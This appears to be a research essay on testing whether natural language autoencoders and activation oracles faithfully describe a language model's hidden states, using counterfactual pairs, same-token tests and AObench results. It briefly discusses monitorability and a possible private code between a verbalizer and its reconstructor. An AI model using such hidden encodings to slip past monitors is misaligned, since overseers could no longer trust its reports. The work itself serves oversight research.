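An NLA receives no question, so its output must be scored another way. A natural method is to test whether one can tell which hidden state a description belongs to. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls this identification and contrasts it with discrimination, which is telling a true description of a hidden state from a false one of the same state. A description that is excellent for identification can still be useless for discrimination. For example, if one conversation is about trademark law and the others are about cooking, chess and tax, the false description "a question about copyright law" still picks out the right conversation.

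NLA training rewards only the ability to rebuild the hidden state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) therefore argue that a successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the state, but not that the description's claims about the state are true. Their argument is conceptual. In October 2026, Denamganaï tested it experimentally on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using hidden states from 40 real conversations.

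The test needs a reader to judge descriptions, and Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor. It turned each candidate description into a vector, and the candidate whose vector was closest in direction to the true hidden state was selected. The reconstructor has advantages that no human reader would have, since it was trained with the verbalizer and its vectors are compared directly with the hidden state. To test identification, Denamganaï compared the NLA's description of each conversation with descriptions of eight other conversations. The correct description was selected in all 320 comparisons.

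The discrimination test used a separate language model to rewrite the NLA's description so that one claim changed and nearly everything else stayed the same. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï kept only the rewrites that a second model confirmed had changed the meaning, which left 35 conversations. The original description beat its rewrites 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 47 to 73 per cent, so the result is compatible with no discrimination. Random word swaps of the same size came out at chance, which hints at a weak bias toward the truth, but the difference is small.

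This is because a one-claim rival increased the reconstruction's angular error by only 0.06 degrees on average, whereas a description of another conversation increased it by almost 24. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was far more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim. Given a rival, the reconstructor still picked the right conversation out of all 40 in 94.9 per cent of cases, compared with 95.0 per cent given the original.

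Earlier in the year, Dingeto had reached a similar result with a different method. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced each with a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for about 2 per cent of the claims. This figure is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28 per cent of the time. Reconstruction held up under paraphrase but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general topic.

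Several features of Denamganaï's experiment limit what the 60.2 per cent result shows. The experiment covers one NLA, and every rival concerns something the conversation itself settles, so claims about what the target was planning or had inferred remain untested. Denamganaï did not run the obvious text-only baseline, in which a reader compares the descriptions with the transcript. The design also assumes that the NLA's original description is true, but NLAs sometimes invent details. If the claim that was altered was already wrong, there is no reason to expect the original to beat the rival. Some of the failures may therefore come from the verbalizer's inventions rather than the reconstructor's insensitivity, which is also a problem for anyone relying on the descriptions.

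The score may also depend on a private code between the two halves of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor. In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew the full content of every hidden state, the two regularly converged on false wordings that the reconstruction depended on. When a separately trained reconstructor did the scoring, that dependence mostly vanished, while dependence on true claims remained. Denamganaï looked for such a code in the released NLA and found little sign of one, since a paraphrase by an outside model did only slight damage. Even so, scoring with a model that never trained alongside the verbalizer is an easy precaution.

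A counterfactual pair makes identification much closer to discrimination. The competing description comes from an input that differs in one attribute, so getting the general topic right no longer helps. Reconstruction error is unsuitable for scoring the pair because one claim changes the reconstructed vector very little. Instead, a judge who does not know which member a description came from should look for the attribute value. The verbalizer passes the pair if each description states its own member's value and omits the other's. A description fails if it is vague or mentions both values.

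A decoder can pass this test even if its descriptions name the wrong attribute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited prompts to be more realistic and found that their NLAs mentioned being tested less often, as one would expect if the descriptions reported the target's belief that it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a hidden state recording only that a prompt looks artificial would respond to the edits in the same way. The edits changed more than one attribute, so the result doesn't show which one the descriptions reflect.

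## How to change one attribute and nothing else

A counterfactual pair supports a conclusion about an attribute only if nothing else important changed with it. The notation x(a, c) separates the attribute value from its context, but an experimenter edits words, and most words carry several properties. Replacing "Milan" with "Munich" changes the city, the country and the local language, and it makes a resident named Giulia slightly less likely. Some of these changes follow from the attribute, so a good verbalizer may report them. Others result only from the choice of words, and a poor verbalizer can use them to reach the right answer.

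### Earlier counterfactual datasets

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, words that differ by a single sound, to show that the sound affects meaning in a given language. Between 2019 and 2022, three projects applied the idea to whole texts and revealed a lot about unintended changes.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,500 film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes, but they differed over which changes were necessary. Some swapped adjectives, some added quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, and some changed the star rating. Two workers edited each review, and they overlapped on only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed.

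The unedited text also carried information about sentiment. When Kaushik and colleagues removed the edited passages from the training reviews, three simple classifiers trained on the remainder still classified 58 to 60 per cent of complete reviews correctly, though BERT, a larger model, stayed at chance. Words like "romantic" tended to occur in favourable reviews and "horror" in unfavourable ones. Training on originals and revisions together removed this correlation, because each review's unedited text then appeared with both sentiments.

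BERT distinguished original reviews from revised ones with 77 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, so the edits left detectable traces. If the originals in a test were always positive and the revisions always negative, a verbalizer could use those traces to infer the sentiment. Half of the edits should therefore go in each direction.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took test items from ten datasets and had experts, mostly the people who had built the datasets, edit the items by hand. The edits changed the correct answer but kept any misleading word patterns in the original. To check that the new items were not simply harder, researchers who had not written the edits answered both versions for four of the datasets. Their scores fell only slightly on film reviews, from 94.3 to 93.9, but fell from 95.2 to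 88.4 on Quoref, a set of questions about what phrases in a passage refer to. Even careful experts can therefore change an item's difficulty along with its answer.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of explanation methods, again used crowd workers but added a stricter check. The workers changed one aspect of a restaurant review at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise), expanding 2,299 originals into a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled all four aspects of every text, including the three the editor was meant to leave alone. Two versions of a review counted as a pair only if their labels differed on a single aspect. The majority label matched the editor's goal for 99 per cent of edits. However, many edits were large, and a pair whose other three labels match can still differ in length, tone or other unlabelled details.

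Small edits also have drawbacks. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who follow simple patterns may change only a few of the features that determine a label. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) object that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They generate looser rewrites instead, which sometimes worked better as training data than edits written by people. In a test of a verbalizer, however, every additional change is another possible explanation for a correct answer. The objection still matters, because a sentiment test that always swaps "loved" for "hated" may only test whether the verbalizer responds to those two words.

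### Five attributes

The pairs below are invented. A slash separates the wording of the two members, and the answers follow the same order.

| Attribute | Pair | Question | Answers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | "Anna's train to Madrid / Berlin leaves at noon." | Which country is Anna going to? | Spain / Germany | Computed state |
| Sentiment | "I loved / hated the film. My sister drove us home." | Did the writer like the film? | Yes / No | Stated fact |
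| Language | "The shop opens at nine." / "Le magasin ouvre à neuf heures." | What language is the text in? | English / French | Stated fact |
| Stated fact | "The meeting is on Tuesday / Thursday. Please bring the agenda." | On which day is the meeting? | Tuesday / Thursday | Stated fact |
| Persona | "I spent all day marking essays / milking cows. What should I cook tonight?" | What is the user's job? | Teacher / Farmer | Computed state |

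The question determines what is tested as much as the pair does. If the experimenter asks which city Anna is travelling to, the entity pair tests a stated fact. The text doesn't name the country, so if the question asks for that instead, either the target model or the verbalizer has to supply it. "Computed state" in the table therefore describes what the experimenter hopes to test, and showing that the target model had worked out the answer takes further checks.

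**Entity.** Replacing Madrid with Berlin unavoidably changes the local language, the climate and many associated facts, but differences in word frequency can be avoided. If one name is much more common than the other, a verbalizer that favours common names will get that member of the pair right without reading the activation. Rare names also tend to split into more tokens. The two names should therefore be about equally common, and each should be the correct answer equally often.

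**Sentiment.** Negative opinions often come with negations. When workers for Kaushik and colleagues made negative reviews positive, "nothing" and "never" were among the ten words they removed most often. Emphasis and register can also change, as when "a thoughtful film" becomes "total rubbish". Swapping "loved" for "hated" avoids most of these changes. To test a computed state, the text can describe behaviour without stating an opinion, such as the writer seeing the film again the next day or leaving halfway through.

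A stated fact is the easiest attribute to isolate, provided its value is arbitrary. For example, a meeting can plausibly fall on a Tuesday or a Thursday. "The museum is closed on Monday" is a worse choice, because many museums close on Mondays and a verbalizer could guess the answer. Contradicting common knowledge introduces a second difference. If one input in the pair gives Australia's capital as Canberra and the other as Sydney, the two differ in truth as well as in the city named, and the target model's activations may reflect the falsehood.

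**Persona.** Of all the attributes, persona has the most associations with others. Milking cows, for example, suggests the countryside, an early start and, to many readers, a man. The system prompts in the LatentQA dataset state the persona outright, which makes the job explicit but does not remove the stereotypes. Giving the assistant a persona can also change the style of everything it writes afterwards. A later design avoids the problem by shuffling invented personas between copies of the target, so the prompt no longer determines the answer.

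Changing one attribute of a text can also change associated attributes in the target's hidden state, even when the text is well controlled. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, built pairs that differed only in how formal the English was, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". They averaged the differences between the hidden states of the two versions to get a steering vector, then added it to the hidden states of the model UniAR while it generated images. Steering towards formality produced suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry, although none of the image prompts mentioned clothing or formality. The difference between two hidden states can therefore include associations that nobody wrote into the texts. If a verbalizer read the hidden state for "I need to go" and mentioned a formal occasion, it might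 be describing the target correctly even though the text mentions no such occasion.

### Crossing language with content

Translation keeps the meaning but changes every token, so a pair of translations is far from a minimal edit. A decoder may identify the language correctly from just one accented letter or common word. Language identification is also easy. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, an activation oracle for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 92.5 per cent on a language identification task absent from its training data, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

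Language also carries cultural associations. Zeng and colleagues built a steering vector from 100 English sentences and their French translations, and it added mansard roofs, ornate squares and shop signs in invented French-looking words to UniAR's images. Each sentence meant the same as its translation, so they differed in language, not in whether they were about France. Scenes that a prompt explicitly placed in East Asia stayed East Asian. The corresponding vector for English and Chinese mostly added lettering, so the strength of these associations varies with the language.

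A more useful design varies content as well as language, with four texts:

| | Opens at nine | Opens at ten |
|---|---|---|
| English | "The shop opens at nine." | "The shop opens at ten." |
| French | "Le magasin ouvre à neuf heures." | "Le magasin ouvre à dix heures." |

The verbalizer answers two questions about each text, always in English: what language is it in, and when does the shop open? The answer about the language should change only between rows, and the answer about the time only between columns. If a verbalizer gets the time right only for the English texts, its success may depend on English words. If it gets the time right for all four texts, it has recovered something common to both wordings, although text inversion followed by translation would also produce the right answers.

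Because the translations differ in length, the experimenter cannot simply read the hidden state at the same position in each. Zeng and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each sentence, reasoning that language is a property of the whole sentence. A verbalizer that expects individual hidden states may handle an average badly. The experimenter could instead end all four texts with the same string, such as the shop's telephone number, and read the hidden state there, but its position will still differ between texts unless the sentences have equal token length.

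### Lining up the tokens

When only a word or two changes, exact alignment is usually possible:

1. Run each candidate value through the target's own tokenizer, in its place in the sentence. A word can split differently after a space than at the start of a line.
2. Keep only values that occupy the same number of tokens.
3. Compare the full token sequences of the two members and confirm that they differ only at the edited positions.
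4. Read both members at the same position or positions.

If the two values of the attribute have different numbers of tokens, every word after the edit shifts by one or more places in one member of the pair. A difference between the hidden states may then partly reflect position, and a fixed reading position may fall on different words. Tokenizers differ, so the matching has to be repeated for each new target model. Using only single-token values favours common words, so the results may not hold for rare names.

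Choosing where to stop the sentence needs as much care. For most of their steering vectors, Zeng and colleagues filled the template "a {subject} is {pole}" with 100 subjects, which gave pairs like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and took the hidden state at the last token. That suited their aim of finding a direction for happiness and seeing whether it could steer a model, but it would be a very weak test of a verbalizer. The last token is the edited word, and its hidden state is the most likely to reveal that word. A verbalizer could be right every time by naming the current token, whether or not the target had connected the mood with the chef.

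Reading the activation at a later word that both members of the pair share avoids this. An example is "stove" in "The chef is happy. The soup is on the stove" and in the same text with "sad" in place of "happy". The added words must fit both members equally well. "She is singing in the kitchen" would not work, because it suggests happiness and so fits "sad" less well.

Another of their pairs contrasts "a flower is far away" with "a flower is nearby". The final words, "away" and "nearby", differ in grammar as well as distance, and "far away" has one more word than "nearby". If both sentences ended in the same word, the reading position would at least fall on that word in each.

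A quirk of the sentence template also affects every subject placed in it, so one hundred subjects in one template are not one hundred independent tests. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether a change such as clean to dirty moves the vector in a consistent direction in 46 vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. Within one type of scene, such as kitchens or carpets, they detected a consistent direction in 99.5 per cent of cases, but a direction found in one type carried over to another in only 51.8 per cent. For dry to wet, the figures were 97.8 and 18.3 per cent. The experiment used images and no verbalizer, so it is only an analogy, but it is still a good reason to use several templates, with different grammar and subject matter, and to report the accuracy for each.

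### Crossing names with cities

To test whether a verbalizer can recover which city a person lives in, an experimenter who wants natural sentences might write "Giulia lives in Milan and needs a bicycle" and "Greta lives in Munich and needs a bicycle". This pair changes the name along with the city, so a verbalizer that recovers only the name can still pass by inferring the Italian city from "Giulia" and the German one from "Greta".

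The remedy is to use every name with every city. The answers of two imaginary verbalizers would then be these:

| Input | Correct answer | Verbalizer that uses the name | Verbalizer that uses the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giulia, Milan | Milan | Milan | Milan |
| Giulia, Munich | Munich | Milan | Munich |
| Greta, Milan | Milan | Munich | Milan |
| Greta, Munich | Munich | Munich | Munich |

The experimenter scores two pairs that keep the name and change the city, one for Giulia and one for Greta. The verbalizer that uses the name fails both pairs, and its item accuracy drops from 100 per cent on the original pair to 50 per cent.

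Giulia's two sentences alone would have been enough to show the failure, but not its cause. A verbalizer that always says "Milan" and one that bases its answer on the name would both say "Milan" for her sentences. Greta's sentences distinguish them because the first would still say "Milan", while the second would switch to "Munich".

Real verbalizers will probably mix these habits. Suppose one reads the city successfully 60 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses from the name. It is always right when name and city match the stereotype, and right 60 per cent of the time when they clash. In general, if r is the share of cases in which it reads the city,

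accuracy on matching inputs − accuracy on clashing inputs = 1 − r.

The verbalizer relied on the name 40 per cent of the time, so the gap here is 40 points. Its pair accuracy is 60 per cent because each pair contains one matching and one clashing input. It would have scored 100 per cent on the original, uncrossed pair.

The same scheme works for larger sets. Ten contexts and four cities give 40 inputs, and each context provides six pairs of cities, for 60 pairs in all. Knowing the context doesn't help in guessing the city, because every city occurs once in each context. Each input belongs to three pairs, so the margin of error should be based on the ten contexts rather than on 60 independent trials.

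Crossing attributes can create odd combinations. An Italian name in Munich is unremarkable, but if a "teacher" spends the day milking cows, the target might represent the job less clearly. Low accuracy on clashing inputs could therefore come from the target rather than the verbalizer. Swapping hidden states between runs, a check described later, helps to distinguish these two causes. Combinations that are merely less common are preferable where possible.

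The order of the options in a closed question can strongly affect the answer. Zeng and colleagues steered UniAR with a vector for camera height, then asked the steered model itself, rather than a verbalizer, whether a shot was taken "from above or below". Reversing the two words affected the answer more than the steering did.

### A question about what stayed the same

When one attribute changes, a verbalizer should change its answer about that attribute but keep its answers about everything else. In all four sentences about Giulia and Greta, the correct answer to "What does the woman need?" is "a bicycle". If a verbalizer switches to "a beer glass" when the city becomes Munich, the change of city has wrongly affected its answer about what she needs.

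The two answers must be correct as well as the same. A verbalizer that always says "a bicycle" would give matching answers, so other contexts should mention a lamp or a coat instead. The crossed design already supplies one question of this kind, because changing the city leaves the woman's name the same, and vice versa.

A changed answer can also mean that the pair is faulty. One way to check, suggested by CEBaB's labels, is to show both texts to readers who aren't given the hidden states and ask them the same question. If their answer changes too, the edit altered more than it should have. If only the verbalizer's answer changes, the cause is in the hidden state or the verbalizer.

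The unedited attribute must not be a consequence of the edited one. When the food in a CEBaB review went from bad to good, the reviewer's overall rating rose by an average of 1.84 stars out of five. A test that edits the food and requires the answer to "How many stars?" to stay the same would therefore penalize correct answers. The unedited attribute should also be explicit in the text. The formality pair from Zeng and colleagues, for example, contains no description of the speaker's clothes. If the question were "What is the speaker wearing?", a change in the decoder's answer from jeans to a suit could be an accurate report of the target's associations.

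For free-text descriptions, a judge can check whether each one gives the unedited detail correctly. An omission is harder to interpret here than in the answer to a direct question, since a description may simply leave the bicycle out, so it makes sense to count omissions separately from contradictions.

### When no exact pair exists

Some attributes cannot be edited on their own. Zeng and colleagues made their image pairs by asking an image editor to change one thing, such as a facial expression, and preserve everything else. They inspected the results by hand and had to redo fewer than 5 per cent. But when they wanted the same scene from an onlooker's and a participant's viewpoint, only one pair in twelve was usable, because the editor had to reinvent the whole scene. Turning a real conversation with a teacher into one with a farmer is similarly hard, because the job may affect every message.

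Sonthalia and colleagues faced this with photographs and handwriting. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, and a collection rarely contains two images that match in all such respects. They therefore built approximate pairs. Given n images of a 2 and n images of a 3, with vectors e₁, …, eₙ and e′₁, …, e′ₙ, they chose the one-to-one matching π that minimizes

Σₖ ‖eₖ − e′_π(k)‖.

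The method pairs each 2 with a 3 so that the total distance between paired images is as small as possible. It assumes that images with similar vectors are also similar in the properties that should stay fixed. As a baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues used random pairs of images from the pooled collection.

Copying this method for verbalizers would mean selecting partners by the hidden states under test, which may favour pairs in which the attribute barely affects those states. Matching on properties of the text avoids this problem. Abraham and colleagues did something similar for a baseline, replacing a rewritten review with a different real review whose predicted labels matched the rewrite's. This substitute predicted changes in a classifier's output better than nearly all the explanation methods they tested. That is encouraging for averages over many pairs, but provides little evidence about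 whether any one pair is well matched.

An approximate pair also has no 25 per cent ceiling, because that ceiling depended on a shared context. If the contexts differ, a verbalizer that learns nothing about the attribute itself can answer from the context, and in the worst case it passes every pair. Before the test, the experimenter should therefore remove the passages that reveal the attribute and measure how often a text-only model can still guess it, much as Kaushik and colleagues did with their film reviews. If the model can still tell teachers from farmers in 80 per cent of the conversations once every mention of work is removed, a verbalizer that scores 80 per cent on the full conversations has not shown that it can read the user's job.

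## Reading the same words after different earlier text

In the pair about the happy or sad chef, the verbalizer reads the word "stove", which occurs in both texts. A whole test can be built on that arrangement. The experimenter edits something early in the input, keeps every later word the same, and gives the verbalizer hidden states only from the later words. Here is an invented example, again with a slash between the two wordings:

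"Anna is allergic to nuts / fish. The restaurant is on the corner opposite the bank, and it opens at seven."

The question is what Anna is allergic to, and the verbalizer reads the activations over the words "it opens at seven". A verbalizer that only recovers those words gets the same text from both members of the pair, and that text contains no information about the allergy.

### How identical words get different hidden states

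Information moves between token positions in the attention step of each layer. Leaving out some scaling, one part of that step computes, for position t,

aₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ W hₛ

where s runs over position t and all earlier positions, hₛ is the vector at position s, and W is a matrix of trained weights. The number αₜₛ is the share of its attention that position t gives to position s. The shares are positive and add up to 1. The layer adds aₜ to the vector already at position t and then processes each position separately.

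Before the first layer, the vector at "seven" is the same in both members because it depends only on the token. The attention step then adds a sum that includes the allergy. If "seven" gives 2 per cent of its attention to the allergy word, the results for the two members differ by about

0.02 · W(h_nuts − h_fish).

The shares also shift slightly because they depend on which words are present. From the second layer on, information about the allergy can also reach "seven" indirectly, through words such as "restaurant" whose vectors changed in the first layer.

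This difference may be large or negligible. The allergy is irrelevant to opening hours, so the target's hidden state at "seven" may contain almost no information about it. If the text instead ended with "she asked the waiter to leave out the", the target would need that information to predict the next word, and its hidden state at the final "the" would very probably contain it.

A verbalizer that recovers only the words at the reading position misses this difference, so its pair accuracy cannot exceed 25 per cent.

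### Problems with missing information

Jakkli and colleagues used this design to test whether an activation oracle could detect that its target was missing information. They wrote complete and incomplete versions of 25 problems. In one problem, the complete version gave the length and width of a rectangular swimming pool (25 and 10 metres), and the incomplete version gave only its floor area (250 square metres). The target, Qwen3-32B, wrote out its reasoning for both versions, and that reasoning showed confusion on the incomplete ones.

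The experimenters took 54 short segments from this reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which fit either version and contain no hint that anything is missing. The oracle received a segment's hidden states from halfway up the target's layers and answered whether the target was missing information. In a third condition, the target again reasoned about the incomplete version, but the experimenters inserted the exact tokens from its reasoning about the complete version where the oracle read the hidden states.

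| Prompt | Words at the reading position | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the target's reasoning about the complete prompt | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the target's reasoning about the incomplete prompt | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from its reasoning about the complete prompt | 57% |

The first and last rows form the counterfactual pair, with the same words after different prompts. The oracle gave both members the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It named what was missing in 0 of 54, although the post's opening summary gives 1 of 54. The 59 per cent in the first row are all false alarms, because those prompts were complete.

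The results look even worse when scored as pairs. The percentages correspond to 32 reports of missing information with the complete prompt and 31 with the incomplete one. Only one classification changed, so it must have changed in the wrong direction, from "missing" with the complete prompt to "not missing" with the incomplete one. The oracle therefore passed none of the 54 pairs, while random guessing would have passed about 13. Its item accuracy was 49 per cent, close to what guessing would give, because it gave the same answer to both prompts in 53 pairs and so got one of the two right each time. Its answers seem to have depended on the words. With the incomplete prompt, reports of missing information fell from 78 to 57 per cent when words from the other run replaced the target's own.

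Jakkli and colleagues list this among the tasks where text inversion does not help. Recovering the words being read would not help, but the borrowed words in the last row came after reasoning in which the target had difficulty with an incomplete problem. The oracle could have answered correctly by recovering a little of that reasoning, so on these segments it failed even at the kind of inversion its training encourages.

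The failure may not be entirely the oracle's, because the target may not have carried the difference to those tokens. To continue a phrase like "No, because it's a", the target mostly has to predict the next noun, which it could do without representing what the problem lacks. A probe trained to separate the two sets of hidden states would have helped settle this. Jakkli and colleagues trained one for their sycophancy pairs but report none for this experiment. The inserted words may also have fit poorly with the confused reasoning around them, in which case the hidden states would partly reflect the mismatch.

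It is also unclear how far targets represent that information is missing. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues adapted the task for their own benchmark, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the target as lacking a key fact without detecting the gap. The blog version says such items may be impossible for oracles. If the target never detected the gap, there would be no computed state of confusion to read. This is hard to reconcile with the visible confusion in the original experiment, but a target can be confused about a problem without representing the cause at every word.

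Finally, the classifications are coarse, so an oracle's preference for "missing" could fall from 90 to 60 per cent between members of a pair without changing its answer. Comparing the percentages would detect that shift. Bauer and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance on this task to biased default answers.

### Editing the target's reasoning

In the same project, Jakkli and colleagues changed the reasoning but kept the prompt the same. Reasoning models often stop, write "Wait", and go back over a step. The researchers flagged 2,300 such turns in Qwen3-32B's work on arithmetic problems and chose ones where the preceding text did not make the reason for turning back obvious. In one, the target wrote that the result should be −4006 and then added, "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." The oracle received hidden states from the last few tokens before the turn, from "Wait"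 and the full stop before it, or from both. The researchers asked it whether the target was missing information, uncertain or considering alternatives, and if so, about what.

About 10 per cent of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, roughly 100 of the 2,300 turns remained. The researchers made the edits to find out where these remaining answers came from.

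Each edit started from a backtrack whose reason the oracle had named correctly. The researchers put a different mistake into the earlier reasoning and kept the tokens at the reading position the same. The target should now backtrack for a different reason, and an oracle that reads the reason should change its answer to match.

Planting a reason turned out to be difficult. After many edits the target stopped backtracking altogether, or backtracked for a reason unrelated to the new mistake. The post does not say how many edits failed in this way, so the cases that worked may be unusual. It gives results for 15 edited pieces of reasoning in mathematics, logic and physics:

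| Oracle's answer after the edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed to the new reason | 8 |
| Stayed the same | 5 |
| Changed to a wrong reason | 2 |

In one case, the target was checking that 17 × 23 is 391. Its original reasoning used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the oracle answered that the target was exploring algebraic identities to simplify the multiplication. The edited reasoning checked only the last digit and ended by noting that this "only checks the units digit". The oracle then answered that the target was uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit". Both times, the oracle read activations from the same tokens, a full stop followed by "Wait" and a comma.

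That answer is correct, but the words "units digit" appeared immediately before the reading position. All eight correct updates likewise restated a keyword from just before the tokens that the oracle read. The more cautious conclusion in the conference version is that the oracle's correct answers "mostly restate keywords near the probe".

For the oracle to make the eight updates, information from before the reading position must have reached it through the hidden states. If it had recovered only "Wait" and its punctuation, it would have had no basis for changing its answer. In all 15 cases, the original answer was right for the original text but would have been wrong after the text changed. The experiment can't show whether the oracle used the target's reason for backtracking or a phrase the target had just written.

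A perfect reader of the target's reasons might have given much the same answers, because people and models tend to reconsider what they have just said, and the reason for a "Wait" is often in the previous sentence. The overlap with a keyword makes the updates suspect but doesn't prove that they came from text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues filtered the original turns for cases that the nearby text could explain, but they acknowledge that they did not do this for the regenerated reasoning. The example also shows that the edits followed the plan only loosely, since this edit replaced one method of checking with another and neither contains a mistake.

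### The same-token test in AObench

Bauer and colleagues included this design in AObench, a set of eleven evaluations for activation oracles released in June 2026. Their version, called "Not Just Reading Tokens" or activation sensitivity, gives an oracle hidden states from identical tokens in different earlier contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. They call it "a relatively clean test" of whether an oracle uses information specific to the activations.

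An oracle can score well on difference more easily than on pair accuracy, because its answers don't have to be correct. Suppose an oracle reads "it opens at seven" and answers "eggs" for one member of the allergy pair and "milk" for the other. These count as different answers even if both are wrong. An oracle that samples its answers at random may also give different answers for the same hidden states. The experimenter can measure this by asking the question twice about one member of each pair. If the answers differ meaningfully in 70 per cent of pairs, but also in 50 per cent of repeats, only the 20-point excess can be due to the earlier text.

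Bauer and colleagues report "significant uplift" on this test from a new training recipe, but the scores they state in the text are for AObench as a whole. The overall score, adjusted so that chance is zero, rose from 0.244 with the original recipe to 0.435 with the new one. Every oracle in the comparison was trained on 50 million tokens, slightly fewer than the original oracles used.

Replacing LatentQA with a new set of conversational questions helped most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. It was told to make the question hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from the first part's hidden states. The oracle was then trained to answer from those hidden states. This change alone raised the overall score to 0.310.

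Bauer and colleagues also changed the text used to train the oracles to predict nearby words, replacing web pages with reasoning that the target itself had written. Predicting the next words of a web page mainly requires knowing the words before them, and the researchers hoped that using the target's own reasoning would reward the oracle for reading what the target was about to do. On its own, this change raised the score only to 0.274.

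They also doubled the strength with which the target's vector enters the oracle, making the formula h′ = h + 2‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖, and gave the oracle several layers at once. In the paper, reading five adjacent layers gave a gain of about 0.05. But the abstract of the conference version reports that using several layers reduced the training loss without substantially improving evaluation results, so this part of the recipe is the least certain.

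Some of the improvement on the same-token test may come from a change in style, as the answers became more specific. Jakkli and colleagues classed 49.4 per cent of 77 answers from the original oracles as vague or generic. An oracle that always answers that the target is "uncertain about its calculations" will fail a test that requires different answers, even if it has read something from the activations. If training makes its answers more specific, they will differ more often, whether or not they are right. The new recipe raised the adjusted score for specificity from 0.076 to 0.205. It also reduced hallucination, according to Bauer and colleagues, so invented details are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scoring each answer against its own context would show how much of the improvement reflects greater accuracy.

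A similar idea worked poorly as a training signal. Bauer and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward that included a "swap test", which checks whether the oracle's answer changes when it receives hidden states from a meaningfully different context. The reward also covered specificity, insight, following instructions and not being obviously wrong. Performance improved on some evaluations and fell on others. They attribute the difficulty mainly to the language model judge, which could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

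### Recovering the distant text

Even if all the words near the reading position match, a verbalizer may recover the edited word from further back. The hidden states at "it opens at seven" can contain "nuts" as a remembered word, and with fixed weights, no choice of position rules this out in principle. In the swimming pool problem, an oracle that recovered the prompt could itself detect that the length and width were missing, so a correct answer would not show whether the target had detected it.

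Oracles can recover words from before the reading position. Jakkli and colleagues asked one to predict the tokens just before those it was reading in a piece of reasoning. It scored 0.45 on F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, while a language model that saw only the words being read scored 0.20. For the tokens that came next, the scores were 0.38 and 0.30. The post counts these results in the oracle's favour because they show that it extracts something from the hidden states. In a same-token test, however, they are a reason for caution, because text inversion requires the same ability to recover earlier words. The experiment tested only nearby tokens, so it doesn't show how well an oracle recovers text from hundreds of tokens earlier.

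Bauer and colleagues compared the oracle with a model trained on the same objective but given all the text up to the reading position and no hidden states. In one early run, a copy of the target trained this way performed about as well as the oracle, although they were too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. They add that if such a model matched oracles on every task, oracles could still show whether a particular hidden state contains a piece of information, or help to audit a different model, but they would be no better for monitoring than reading the text.

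An experimenter can roughly estimate how much distant text a verbalizer recovers by adding a detail that the target has little need to carry forward. The first sentence might become "Anna, who left her umbrella at home, is allergic to nuts / fish". The verbalizer then answers two questions from the same hidden states, one about the allergy and one about what Anna left at home. If it gets both right, it is probably recovering the sentence. If it gets only the allergy right, it probably isn't recovering the whole sentence, though it may still have recovered the single word "nuts". The object left at home should vary between contexts so that the verbalizer can't reliably get it right by guessing "an umbrella".

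### Choosing the gap, the words and the baseline

The relevant distance is the gap between the last token that differs and the first token the verbalizer reads. In the multiplication example, the gap was zero because the edited passage ended immediately before the identical tokens being read. Activation oracles were trained to recover up to 20 preceding tokens, so a shorter gap leaves the edit within their training range. A longer gap is safer, but neither project varied it, so their results do not establish a safe minimum. Testing several gaps is better than using only one. The experimenter can lengthen the shared text between the edit and the reading position and report pair accuracy for each length.

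If accuracy falls over longer gaps, a probe on the same hidden states helps show whether the target lost the information or the verbalizer failed to recover it. The shared text should also be about equally natural after both edits. To check this, one can compare the probabilities the target assigns to the shared words in the two members of each pair, then discard pairs in which one is much lower.

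If the target writes its own continuation after the edit, it will often write about the edited material, which puts the answer next to the reading position. Fixing the intervening words in advance is safer, because the experimenter can search them for either answer, its synonyms and obvious clues. When this isn't possible, as in some studies of a model's own reasoning, the experimenter can give a text-only model the last 20 or so tokens before the reading position and set aside the pairs it answers correctly. Applied to the edited reasoning, this check would probably have removed most of the eight successes.

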